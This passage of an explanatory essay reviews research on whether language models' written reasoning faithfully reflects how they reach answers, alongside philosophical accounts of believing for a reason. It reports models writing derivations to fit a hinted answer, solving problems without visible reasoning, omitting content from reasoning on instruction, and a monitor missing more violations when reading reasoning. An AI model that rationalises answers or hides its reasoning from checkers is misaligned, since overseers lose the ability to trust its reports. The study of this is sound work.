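The last row of the table is the strangest, because the measure points the wrong way. It removes one written step at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes:

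F = (1/T) · Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|.

Here a is the model's answer and T is the number of steps. A hinted answer can get a higher F than a genuine solution, even though a high F is supposed to mean that the written reasoning produced the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with all the steps in place. If it can solve the problem, it can fill in a missing step, so the probability might fall only to 0.85, which makes F 0.05. If it can't solve the problem and relies on the hint, the probability might fall to 0.5, which makes F 0.4.

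Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks how tightly the answer depends on the text. They admit that their design makes this result likely, since the genuine solutions all come from problems that the model could solve. But the measure also did worse than chance on an existing benchmark in which people had labelled solutions as faithful or not. Among solutions with correct answers, its AUROC was 0.333, compared with 0.5 for chance.

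GPT-4o-mini, which read the text of the benchmark solutions, did much better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on incorrect ones. The benchmark's labels are human judgements, however, and the researchers didn't report its scores on the hinted solutions, where the text may contain much less useful information.

The larger weakness is the definition of a hinted solution. The models' output was partly random, so a second attempt could succeed where the first had failed. When the researchers ran Llama again without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems it had supposedly needed the hint for. Some of the "hinted" solutions may therefore be ordinary ones that happened to follow a hint, and in others either the hint or the model's own work may have been enough. Llama failed two further attempts on only 47 of its 185 problems, and Qwen on only 20 of its 70. The probes did slightly better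 on those problems, at about 0.82 and 0.84, which suggests that chance successes had made the two kinds of solution harder to tell apart.

A fairer test would run each problem many times with and without the hint. If a model solved a problem 59% of the time without the hint and always with it, and the hint never disrupted a solution that would have worked, then about 41% of its correct answers with the hint depended on it. Even this result wouldn't show that the model started from the answer and wrote steps to fit it, as Haiku did. Angdembay and colleagues present the claim that Llama and Qwen did this as an inference.

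A more obvious way to produce such solutions is to tell a model the correct answer and ask for a convincing derivation. Probes could recognise these derivations in all seven models tested, but in Llama, a probe trained on them did no better than chance on the benchmark's unfaithful solutions. A probe trained on the hinted solutions did transfer, but only to unfaithful solutions with wrong answers, where its AUROC averaged 0.616 across layers. For correct answers, the average was 0.555, which could be chance. These results give little reason to expect one probe to detect every case where a model had its answer before its reasoning.

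### The floor area of the laboratory

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied details that, unlike hints, have nothing to do with the answer. In one problem, the model must find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and is also told the floor area of the laboratory. The answer is half the mass times the square of the speed, or 36 joules, regardless of the floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives this answer for floors of 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres, but the probability it assigns to the answer falls by nearly two-thirds between the smallest floor and the largest.

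The researchers wrote 155 families of four prompts, in which only one such detail changes. For most families, a computer algebra program checks that the irrelevant quantity doesn't appear in the formula for the answer. A few families instead restate the same quantity in different units, and there the program checks that the conversion is exact. Any change in the model's confidence must then come from the model, because the correct answer can't have changed. A family's sensitivity is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer y between the base prompt and any of the other three:

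S = max over j of [log p(y | base prompt) − log p(y | prompt j)].

A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, but only 25 families were sensitive for both models.

The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the right answer. One problem asks for the torque on a system and mentions the torque on a second system that has no connection to it. The correct answer is 6.928 N·m:

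| Torque on the other system | Qwen's answer | Log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | −45.5 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.6 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.0 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.5 |

This family has an S of 10, one of the highest in the collection. But Qwen got all four versions wrong, and even in the base prompt it gave the correct answer a probability of less than one in a billion billion, so a further fall has little bearing on what it will answer. Qwen came closest to being right, within about 1%, when the irrelevant torque was nearly the same as the correct one. The irrelevant torque seems to have pulled Qwen's answer towards the correct one, and a lenient marker would have given it credit.

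In another problem, the correct answer is a force of 18 newtons, and the irrelevant detail is the temperature of a wall. Qwen answered 6 newtons every time, but its confidence in the correct answer fell most when the temperature was 18 °C. Temperature and force have different units, so Qwen seems to respond to the numeral rather than the physical quantity. Close matches like these are exceptions, though. Among families where the irrelevant quantity had the same units as the answer, sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how close the two values were.

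### Predicting the sensitivity and finding its cause

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before Qwen wrote anything, whether a family would be sensitive. It reached an AUROC of 0.760 on families it hadn't seen. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, and with 135 families the researchers couldn't distinguish the two scores statistically. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly did just as well, at 0.766. Sensitive problems are often hard, so the sensitivity probe may partly be detecting difficulty, but it kept most of its accuracy after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

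The probe's mistakes suggest that it mainly recognises types of problem. It gave one circuit problem a 97% chance of being sensitive, but the irrelevant current in that problem had no effect. Pushing the activity for stable families along the probe's direction made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the probe's scale. So the probe can flag a question as sensitive without identifying the cause.

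To look for the cause, the researchers removed the output of four attention heads in layer 16 on 20 highly sensitive families. They measured

recovery = (S before − S after) / S before,

which is 1 if the sensitivity disappears. The average was 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size. Nearly all of the effect came from one head. Removing the head with the same number had much less effect in the layer before and none in the layer after.

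Removing the heads overcorrected, with a recovery of 1.87. Qwen became more confident in the correct answer when the irrelevant number changed from its base value. The heads evidently carry that number's influence, but Qwen still responds to the number after they are removed. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly moved, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so Qwen's correct answers there didn't depend on these heads. The floor area probably works in the same way, influencing the model's confidence in parallel with whatever produces the 36 joules.

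The causal result holds only for Qwen. In Llama, the same procedure had a similar average effect, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero or negative. The procedure had almost no effect in a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

### A sensible medical question

In the physics problems, an equation shows which details are irrelevant. Irrelevant details are harder to identify in medicine. Lindsey and colleagues described patients to Haiku and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The first patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

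The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, but the patient's details activate features for it. Her pregnancy contributes most, followed by her blood pressure. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder problem. Haiku had therefore used a diagnosis that the evidence supported.

Another patient was a 45-year-old man who had been tired and short of breath for a month, with swollen ankles by evening. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Its graph contains features for two diagnoses, and both sets make "chest" a more likely output. The features for heart failure receive input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath, as they should. The features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, receive only weak input from any of the listed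 symptoms.

Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about here because it helps distinguish the two conditions. A doctor might also ask about it because acute coronary syndrome can kill quickly. Haiku's written rationale mentions that condition and how chest pain would change the diagnosis. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain is in each condition, or whether the danger had influenced its choice of question.

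Perhaps the model just associates heart trouble with chest pain, which would lead to the same question. Or the graph may have missed some of the support for acute coronary syndrome. The graph is the only evidence for this patient, and it can't rule out that the model had a good reason to ask. Researchers could suppress the features for acute coronary syndrome and see whether Haiku still asked about chest pain. They could also give it patients whose symptoms fit heart failure but make a coronary problem less likely. If Haiku's question came from a loose association with the heart, it probably wouldn't change for these patients as a doctor's should.

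### Hard problems without written steps

Haiku had to write down 0.8 before reaching 4, so researchers had a step to trace. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

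According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

A separate forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time at a task length of probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved most on sequential tasks, including questions where each lookup depends on the last. Earlier models often had to write down steps of this kind.

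According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting certain content from their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they did not do so reliably over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

Being able to read a model's written reasoning doesn't always help a checker. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it could also read the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, much as a fluent derivation makes a hinted answer look as if the model had worked it out.

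If a model could divide 4 by 5 without writing out the step, a reader would see only the 4. A tester could still change the user's suggestion to see whether the answer changed with it, but would first have to suspect that the suggestion mattered. Few people would think to test a floor area or a wall temperature this way.

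## Philosophical accounts of believing for a reason

The experiments so far have mostly tested whether a piece of evidence caused an answer. Most philosophers agree that someone holds a belief for a reason only if that reason causes the belief or helps to sustain it. They disagree about what else is required. A reason can cause a belief by accident, much as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight made his hands loosen, and there is no generally accepted way to exclude such cases.

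### Sylvia, the lawyer and the two jurors

Three cases come up often. In the first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. The belief rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause this second belief, but it isn't his reason for believing that his leg hurts.

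Keith Lehrer described the second case in 1971. A lawyer's client almost certainly committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He can see that the argument is good. But the crimes are so grisly that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one person committed all eight. The argument alone could never overcome that desire, so he continues to believe the client is innocent of the eighth murder only because of the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge.

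The third case comes from a 2010 paper by John Turri. Two jurors know the same strong evidence against a defendant, and both conclude from it that he is guilty. One juror sees how the evidence supports this conclusion. The other believes the evidence supports it only because she consulted her tea leaves. Ye retells the case with a detective in place of the second juror, and agrees with Turri that such a person bases the belief on the evidence, but in a bad way, so the belief isn't justified.

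### Reasons as causes

On the simplest causal account, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri argues explicitly that this relation is causal. If you learned that an eyewitness's testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, a juror believes the defendant is guilty, you would conclude that the testimony wasn't her reason.

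Something must also explain why a person believes for one available reason and not another. Turri imagines a master butcher looking at a slab of meat on a scale. He could read its weight from the scale or judge it just as reliably by eye, and he forms his belief in only one of these ways. Causation would explain both points, since causes make a difference to their effects. Turri argues that the existing non-causal theories can't explain both, though he admits a future one might.

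Turri's later paper *Reasons and Basing in Commonsense Epistemology* tested the idea that reasons make a difference, using five stories and 305 participants. In one story, a juror concludes that a defendant is innocent, and a grainy photograph makes either "a difference" or "absolutely no difference" to her thinking. Across all five stories, participants rated the claim that the conclusion was partly based on an item like the photograph at 5.8 out of 7 when they read that it made a difference, and at 2.5 when they read that it made none. Their ratings for "based on" and "made a difference" had a correlation of 0.92, partly because each story stated whether the item made a difference. The result suggests that people expect a reason to make a difference, but not that they think making a difference is enough to make something a reason.

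The man with the scalded leg shows that it isn't. Requiring a shorter causal chain, or one that stays inside the mind, doesn't solve the problem. Turri also describes Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, because some of his neurons malfunction. No outside event or other mental state comes between the two beliefs, yet the lettuce still isn't his reason. And a long chain doesn't prevent someone from believing for a reason, as when they reach a conclusion in several careful steps.

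Causal theorists usually respond to the lawyer example by denying that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Robert Audi objected that the lawyer would have believed the opposite if the cards had come out differently, whatever the evidence (reported in Korcz 1997, *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*). Korcz replies that we can suppose the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it. But then the cards alone can justify his belief, so his being justified no longer shows that he believes it because of the argument. Korcz also appeals to the lawyer's sincere recognition that the argument is good. The underlying dispute is whether that recognition is enough for the lawyer to count as believing because of the argument.

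### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Marshall Swain wanted to keep the link with causation and still agree with Lehrer about the lawyer. In his counterfactual theory, a belief B is based on a reason R if R causes B, or if R would have caused B had B's actual causes been absent while the person still had R and still believed B.

Swain asks us to imagine that there was no card reading and the lawyer believes in his client's innocence anyway. Swain has to stipulate the belief because, without the cards, the lawyer would have gone on thinking his client guilty. If the lawyer does believe in his client's innocence, his desire to believe otherwise can't be stopping him, and with that obstacle gone, the argument would have caused the belief.

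Swain calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. In real overdetermination, both reasons contribute to the belief, like the legs of the five-legged table, and the belief is based on both. The lawyer's argument doesn't contribute, and Turri objects to the theory for that reason. In his example, Curt Schilling pitches the Red Sox to victory while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't played, but he made no difference to this game.

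Joseph Tolliver raised a different problem. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If she hadn't measured the length but had still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's condition therefore makes each belief a basis for the other, although she reasoned in only one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that one could reply by excluding situations where the student has to make an extra inference.

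Korcz changes the lawyer's case so that the card reading also makes the lawyer doubt the complicated argument. Without the cards, she would not have had these doubts, and the argument would have caused her belief. Swain's theory then seems to count an argument that she rejects as one of her reasons. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of Sylvia, because the sight of her is an actual cause, and Swain still needs a way to exclude deviant causes.

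### Believing that the reason is a good one

If the lawyer's recognition of a good argument is enough, the argument may not need to cause anything. On a *doxastic* account (from the Greek for belief), someone's belief is based on a reason if she has the reason and believes it supports the belief. The argument is therefore one of the lawyer's reasons. Seeing Sylvia is not a reason for the man's belief that his leg hurts, because he doesn't think it is evidence for that belief.

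However, people can recognise a good reason and remain unmoved by it, which the doxastic account rules out. Turri's example is Martin, who believes that there is water under the surface of Mars and that conditions suitable for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges each to be good evidence that life exists elsewhere, but he is exhausted, and only the second belief has any effect on him.

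The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of Ezekiel, who believes whatever the leader of his cult tells him. The leader tells him that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his other beliefs are still not based on his belief in God.

On Ye's *causal-doxastic* account, someone believes p for a reason R if and only if R causes her belief *and* does so because she thinks that R supports p. In Ye's comparison, the way engineers built a computer explains why pressing a key on the mouse makes the cursor move. Similarly, her belief that R supports p explains why R causes her to believe p. The man with the scalded leg has no such belief about Sylvia. The lawyer thinks his argument supports what he believes, but the argument doesn't cause his belief.

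This account best explains the case of the two jurors. Both base their beliefs on the evidence, but Ye adds that basing is *proper* only if the person's belief that the evidence supports the conclusion is justified, and the tea-leaf juror's isn't. The same condition explains how someone can lose justification without losing any evidence. For example, a detective might learn that a drug in his coffee has damaged his ability to assess evidence. The fingerprints still point to the murderer, but he is no longer justified in believing that they do.

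Ye rejects a simpler account, in which the reason and the belief about support are just joint causes, because of the following case. Someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices that she is perspiring. Both thoughts caused her belief, but in a deviant way. It isn't clear that Ye's own account avoids this problem. If the thought about the heat excites her only because she also has the thought about support, then the second thought does explain why the first had its effect.

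### Children, tortoises and widgets

A small child can believe there is a table in front of her because she sees one, without having any beliefs about evidence. Critics complain that doxastic accounts *over-intellectualise* belief. Ye replies that a belief about support needn't be conscious or involve the concept of evidence. Something like "if this, then that" is enough. Ye accepts that if a two-year-old has no such belief, her belief about what she sees isn't properly based on her experience, which many people will find harder to accept than the problem it solves.

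A related objection comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts p and "if p, then q", but won't accept q. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, that if both of those are true then q is true, but it still won't accept q. If someone's existing beliefs don't move her to a conclusion, adding another belief about how they support it may not help.

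Ye's condition for proper basing also faces a regress, since the belief about support must itself be justified, perhaps by a further reason that requires its own belief about support. Ye replies that the regress ends with basic beliefs, which are justified without being based on anything. An example is the belief that the step from p and "if p, then q" to q is valid.

In *What the Tortoise Should Do*, Miracchi Titus and Carter raise an objection that this reply doesn't answer. Suppose the belief about support operates as a *widget*, their word for a mechanism that just turns some mental states into others. Then the person isn't responding to what her reasons mean, and adding the belief hasn't helped. But if it operates through her seeing its relevance, we still need an account of what it is to see that relevance. They direct the objection at Adam Leite, who treats the belief about support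 as a background condition and not as a premise, but it seems to apply to Ye as well.

### Giving up the belief

Telling Anna that the examiner mixed up the scripts tested whether she believed she would get an A because of her results. *Dispositional* accounts use this kind of test to define believing for a reason. Roughly, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up if she loses the reason (Bondy 2017, *Epistemic basing relation*).

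A child can meet this condition without any theory of evidence. The man with the scalded leg doesn't meet it, because his leg would still hurt if he learned that the woman wasn't Sylvia. The lawyer doesn't meet it either, because he would keep his belief if someone found a mistake in his argument. Both jurors presumably do, since each would change her mind if the evidence against the defendant were discredited.

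Overdetermined beliefs are a problem for this simple version. Someone with two sufficient reasons won't give up her belief when she loses one of them, so the simple version could imply that neither is her reason. Dispositions can also work in deviant ways. Suppose Wilt's malfunction is permanent, and whenever he stops believing that the lettuce has wilted, the same faulty neurons make him give up his prediction about the Patriots. He now has the right disposition, but the lettuce still isn't his reason for the prediction.

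In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid argues against philosophers who appeal to dispositions to exclude deviant chains. But he thinks a different dispositional account can succeed if it starts from the relation between having good reasons and believing on the basis of them.

### Changing one cause at a time

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, defines basing by what would happen if someone could change one cause of a belief at a time. For a belief to be based on a person's good reasons, he requires three things:

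1. Each reason is a *direct* cause. Changing it could change the belief even while all the other relevant factors stayed fixed.
2. Each reason is an *actual* cause. Removing or changing it would change the belief, if we set the other causes to suitable values. A value is suitable if it would leave the belief as it is so long as the reason also stayed as it is.
3. The reasons are enough together. The person would still hold the belief if they were its only direct causes.

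The second condition is there for overdetermined beliefs. Suppose Sally has good reasons to believe something, but she also wants it to be true, and either her reasons or her wishful thinking would be enough. Let r be 1 if she has the reasons, w be 1 if she engages in wishful thinking, and B be 1 if she holds the belief. Then

B = max(r, w).

Initially, r and w are both 1. Removing only the reasons leaves B at 1, since max(0, 1) = 1, so the reasons would fail a simple test for being a cause. McCain first sets w to 0, which is allowed because B stays at 1 as long as r is 1. Removing the reasons then changes B from 1 to 0. The reasons meet all three conditions, so Sally's belief is based on them, even though she would have held it without them.

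For the man with the scalded leg, we keep the scald fixed and change whether he believes he saw Sylvia. His belief that his leg hurts stays the same, so the belief about Sylvia isn't a direct cause. The lawyer's argument isn't an actual cause. How McCain's conditions classify the tea-leaf juror depends on what we include among her reasons. If we include an appreciation of how the evidence supports guilt, her belief isn't based on all of her reasons, because that appreciation played no part. If we include only the evidence, the conditions don't distinguish her from the careful juror.

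The demand for direct causes implies, awkwardly, that if Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief that t isn't based on p. McCain answers that the belief's justification still depends on p, through q. Whether a cause is direct depends on which intermediate steps count, and he counts mainly mental states. If Sally's reasons make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her believe the conclusion, her belief isn't based on her reasons. But if her reasons cause the belief by a strange route through her neurons, he thinks it is based on them.

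Miracchi Titus and Carter object that a direct cause can still be a mere widget. Suppose someone who is cold wants to get warm, and this desire directly causes her to believe that she will. The desire may even be good evidence, if she normally satisfies desires like that. Whether she is reasoning well or thinking wishfully depends on how she treats the desire, and McCain's conditions don't settle that.

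### Habits and competences

Turri's own solution starts from the distinction between manifesting a trait and merely happening because of it. A glass falls and breaks because it is fragile. A carafe also falls, but someone catches it because it is fragile, so it stays intact. Both outcomes happened because of fragility, but only the breaking *manifests* it. On Turri's account, R is among your reasons for a belief if and only if R's causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. By these he means habits, good or bad, of forming or keeping beliefs, such as trusting your senses or reasoning in certain patterns.

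The man with the scalded leg has a habit of believing that he is in pain when he feels pain, and this habit operates in the last step of the chain. But the whole transition from Sylvia to the leg has to manifest a habit of thought, and he has no habit that connects the two.

Turri uses the same idea to separate deviant events from merely unexpected ones. If a rock bounces down a cliff along an extremely unlikely path and cracks your windscreen, the event is merely unexpected, because there was no way the rock was supposed to go. If a coffee machine malfunctions and starts a fire that happens to boil the water and produce a perfect pot of coffee, the event is deviant, because the machine has features for making coffee and the result doesn't manifest them.

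Ye's counterexample is Joe, who runs whenever he believes he is late for class, and who believes he is running whenever he runs. Joe therefore reliably believes he is running when he believes he is late, but being late isn't his reason for believing it. Turri could reply that this habit isn't purely cognitive because it depends on Joe's legs. Ye answers that ordinary reasoning also passes through physical events, in the brain. This answer seems too quick, since Turri might find a principled difference between legs and neurons, but he would have to say what it is. Turri treats manifestation as a basic notion that we already understand, which gives him little to say about disputed cases.

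His account also does not explain what is wrong with the tea-leaf juror. If she regularly consults tea leaves about evidence, her belief manifests a habit just as the careful juror's does.

Miracchi Titus and Carter object that most of these theories describe basing in general causal terms or add more beliefs to the chain. They propose instead that basing is the exercise of a *competence*, an ability to form beliefs in a way that respects one's aim in forming them. Their account is "knowledge-first" because it starts with people who gain knowledge from other things they know, then extends to other beliefs. The person must appreciate her reasons, and that appreciation must help explain her belief. This requirement excludes Sylvia and Wilt's lettuce, and it seems to exclude the lawyer's argument too, since his appreciation of it doesn't explain his belief.

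This may look circular, because appreciating a reason is close to what the theory was meant to explain. They reply that saying what something is differs from explaining how it works. For example, we can understand that a thermostat is a device that regulates temperature without knowing whether it controls a gas heater or an electric one. But their account gives no test for identifying basing from a description of causes alone, and they don't think it should.

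### Effects that follow the content of the cause

Some philosophers think the important question is which property of the reason made it cause the belief. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, favours the view that a reason must cause the belief in virtue of being a good reason for it, which resembles Brewer's diagnosis of the climber. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief about the leg because the sight of her was unnerving, so the belief isn't based on seeing her.

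In 1979, Christopher Peacocke proposed a way to make a similar idea precise for actions, which he called *differential explanation*. The intention must cause the movement, and the movement must vary systematically with the intention's content, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. If you mean to move your hand ten centimetres to the left, it moves about ten centimetres, and if you mean to move it twenty, it moves about twenty. The climber's movement doesn't meet this condition, because his hands would have loosened in the same way whether he had thought of letting go slowly, quickly or one finger at a time.

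The idea extends to Sylvia, since the man would have had the same belief about his leg if a ghost had startled him instead. But a variation on Joe's case is a problem for it. Suppose that the later Joe thinks he is, the faster he runs, and that he is good at judging his own speed. His belief about his speed now varies systematically with his belief about how late he is, even though being late still isn't his reason for it.

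Peacocke worried about a neurophysiologist who knows what a person intends and produces exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. The movements match the intentions, but Peacocke doubted that they were intentional without qualification, and suggested that the problem was the involvement of a second person's intentions. Moore disagrees, and replaces the scientist with a satellite whose signals to implants in someone's brain happen to produce beliefs along with exactly the right conclusions from them. No other person is involved, and the conclusions still aren't properly based on the beliefs. But in Moore's example the person's reasons don't cause the conclusions, whereas in Peacocke's the person's intentions guide the scientist. Moore's example therefore doesn't show what to think of a device that faithfully passes on the influence of someone's reasons.

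### Could basing be a brain process?

Moore mainly argues that beliefs can't be based on brain processes, and he gives four arguments. First, reasons stand in logical relations to conclusions, unlike neurons exchanging chemicals. Second, people can usually become aware of their reasons, but not of which neurons are firing. Third, they can revise their reasons by thinking about them, but can't directly adjust the flow of ions in a cell. Fourth, beliefs that come from horoscopes, tumours or interfering scientists are badly based because something other than a justifying reason caused them, and ordinary brain activity isn't a justifying reason either.

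One reply is that a person could watch her own brain activity on a scanner while she thinks. Moore answers that access to a reason should be much easier than that. Another reply is that people often forget their reasons or never become conscious of them. Moore accepts this but says that unconscious reasons are at least accessible in principle.

The most important reply is that a person's reasons might be brain processes, or that the brain might put them into effect. Moore allows both. He insists only that the belief must be based on the reason as a reason, and not on the physical properties of the brain process. This makes his conclusion much less surprising than it sounds. The reply also weakens the comparison with the tumour, because the tumour takes the place of the person's reasons in causing a belief, while ordinary brain activity may be how her reasons cause it. The fourth argument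 works only if we assume that the reasons play no part in causing the belief.

### What would make a chain deviant

To decide whether a chain from a reason to a belief is deviant, someone would need to find out quite different things on the different accounts:

| Account | What one would need to know |
|---|---|
| Simple causal | Nothing would help, because any chain from the reason to the belief counts |
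| Counterfactual (Swain) | What separates deviant causes from normal ones, which the theory leaves open |
| Doxastic | Nothing about the chain, only whether the person believes that the reason supports the belief |
| Causal-doxastic (Ye) | Whether a belief about support explains why the reason had its effect and, for proper basing, whether that belief is justified |
| Dispositional | Whether the person would revise the belief on losing the reason |
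| Interventionist (McCain) | Whether another mental state comes between the reason and the belief, and whether the reasons would be enough without the other causes |
| Causal manifestation (Turri) | Whether the whole step from reason to belief manifests one of the person's habits of thought |
| Knowledge-first (Miracchi Titus and Carter) | Whether the person was exercising a competence to respond to what her reasons mean |
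| Reasons as reasons (Moore) | Whether the reason had its effect because it supports the belief |
| Differential explanation (Peacocke, extended to belief) | Whether a reason with a different content would have produced a correspondingly different belief |

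## Which of these routes are deviant

A deviant causal chain begins with something that causes the action or belief, as the climber's wish and the sight of Sylvia did. In a bypass, the evidence doesn't cause the belief or answer. If Barry believes he'll get an A only because he hopes so, his belief isn't based on his exam results, but no deviant chain connects the two, because the results don't cause the belief. There is also no deviant chain when a model represents the year 1984 and then names the host of the Olympics by word association.

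A route is *unexpected* when people don't use it or the model doesn't report it. Such a route may be sound, so it need not be deviant either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), reasons sometimes cause beliefs in ways that are "too strange or indirect" and depart from the normal ones. If "normal" meant "usual among people", Haiku's way of adding would be deviant, since no school teaches it.

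A bad reason can also lead to an action in the ordinary way. If someone bets on a horse because she likes its name, and the horse wins, her reason was poor, but it led to the bet just as a good reason would have. People might describe all of these cases as being right for the wrong reason, but only some of them involve a deviant chain.

### Four questions about a route

Four questions help to sort the cases:

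1. Does the model use the represented evidence?
2. Does the answer vary systematically with the content of that evidence?
3. Does the route stay reliable when someone breaks an incidental association?
4. Does the route itself track what makes the answer correct?

If the model doesn't use the evidence, the case is a bypass. If it does, but the answer to one of the other questions is no, the chain may be deviant. The question about content comes from Peacocke. The question about correctness comes from the idea, shared by Brewer and Moore, that a reason must have its effect because it is a good reason. The invented model that answers "No" whenever it detects an error in a proof fails on reliability, because rewording the question is enough to make it answer wrongly.

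Testing for reliability isn't enough because a test removes only the associations someone has thought of. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image model that recognised horses by a watermark. Every picture of a horse in the training set had one, and so did the test pictures, which came from the same collection. Examining the model's route to its answers could have exposed the problem before anyone tried a picture of a horse without a watermark.

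Passing all four tests doesn't prove that an answer is based on the evidence, because Joe would also pass them in the version where he runs faster the later he thinks he is. But Joe's route includes a bodily action, running, whereas the routes that researchers have traced in models mostly stay inside the network.

| Case and represented evidence | Used? | Answer follows content? | Reliable without the association? | Tracks correctness? | Verdict |
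|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku adds 36 and 59 (sizes and last digits) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unexpected, not deviant |
| Capital for Dallas, through Texas (the state) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not deviant, though the direct route may have been enough |
| Johansson's Olympics, if answered from her nationality (the year 1984) | No | No | No | No | Bypass |
| Othello-GPT trained on random games (the board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unexpected, not deviant |
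| Qwen2.5-32B judges syllogisms (the form) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Form does, plausibility doesn't | Parallel routes, with a different verdict for different arguments |
| Haiku's cosine problem (the user's suggested answer) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rests on the user's word; neither a bypass nor clearly deviant |

Addition is the easiest case, because the estimate and the last digit together justify the answer. If researchers found an unused carry in Haiku, as Dalton's results leave possible for Olmo, that would be a bypass but not a fault. Turri's butcher is no less justified for judging the meat by eye and ignoring the scale.

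Whether Othello-GPT's route is deviant depends on how much of it one examines. The rule about A4 pushes three squares towards "yours" without checking whether there is anything to capture, so on its own it would fail on content and correctness. But later layers usually correct its mistakes, and the moves follow the finished board, so this rule is not enough to make the whole route deviant. The case against deviance is weaker for the model trained on championship games, which sometimes evaluates the same position differently after different openings.

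### Steps that did their work during training

The hardest example of word association to classify is Lin and colleagues' small model, which bypassed b by linking a directly to c. The link is not accidental, because training produced it as a result of b connecting a to c. If b had led to a different answer, training would presumably have linked a to that answer instead.

People have similar beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people can't remember why they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia, yet they still seem justified in believing it. One explanation is that a belief can be based on the reason that produced it, even if that reason no longer sustains it. On that view, the model's answer might still be based on b. The rival explanation is that people need a reason they still have, such as the thought that they have usually been right when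 they felt this sure, and Lin's model has no comparable reason.

The way the model was trained is a further obstacle to giving it credit for b. Someone who has forgotten where she read about tigers once took in the information herself, whereas an optimisation procedure adjusted the model's weights from outside. The model's case is closer to that of Peacocke's neurophysiologist, on which philosophers disagree. It seems fair to call the answer a bypass that isn't merely lucky.

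The association between Scarlett Johansson and the United States, by contrast, comes from her nationality, and would have been just as strong if the 1984 Games had been held somewhere else. A model that relies on this association gives the right answer by luck, whether or not it also represents the year.

The direct route from Dallas to Austin could be like remembering or like guessing. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a forum post from the time of Claude 3, argues that when a model answers at once, it usually relies on human answers in its training documents rather than weighing evidence. The answers it relies on fit the context and resemble sources that proved truthful during fine-tuning. If the direct route stores something that people wrote about the capital of Dallas's state, using it is like remembering what one was told. The model would be guessing if the route only reflects how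 often the two Texan cities appear together. The attribution graph shows an arrow in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Suggested answers and loose associations

In the cosine problem, Haiku reasons in a circle, from the user's suggested answer of 4 to 0.8 and back to 4. It would have given a wrong answer just as readily if the user had suggested one.

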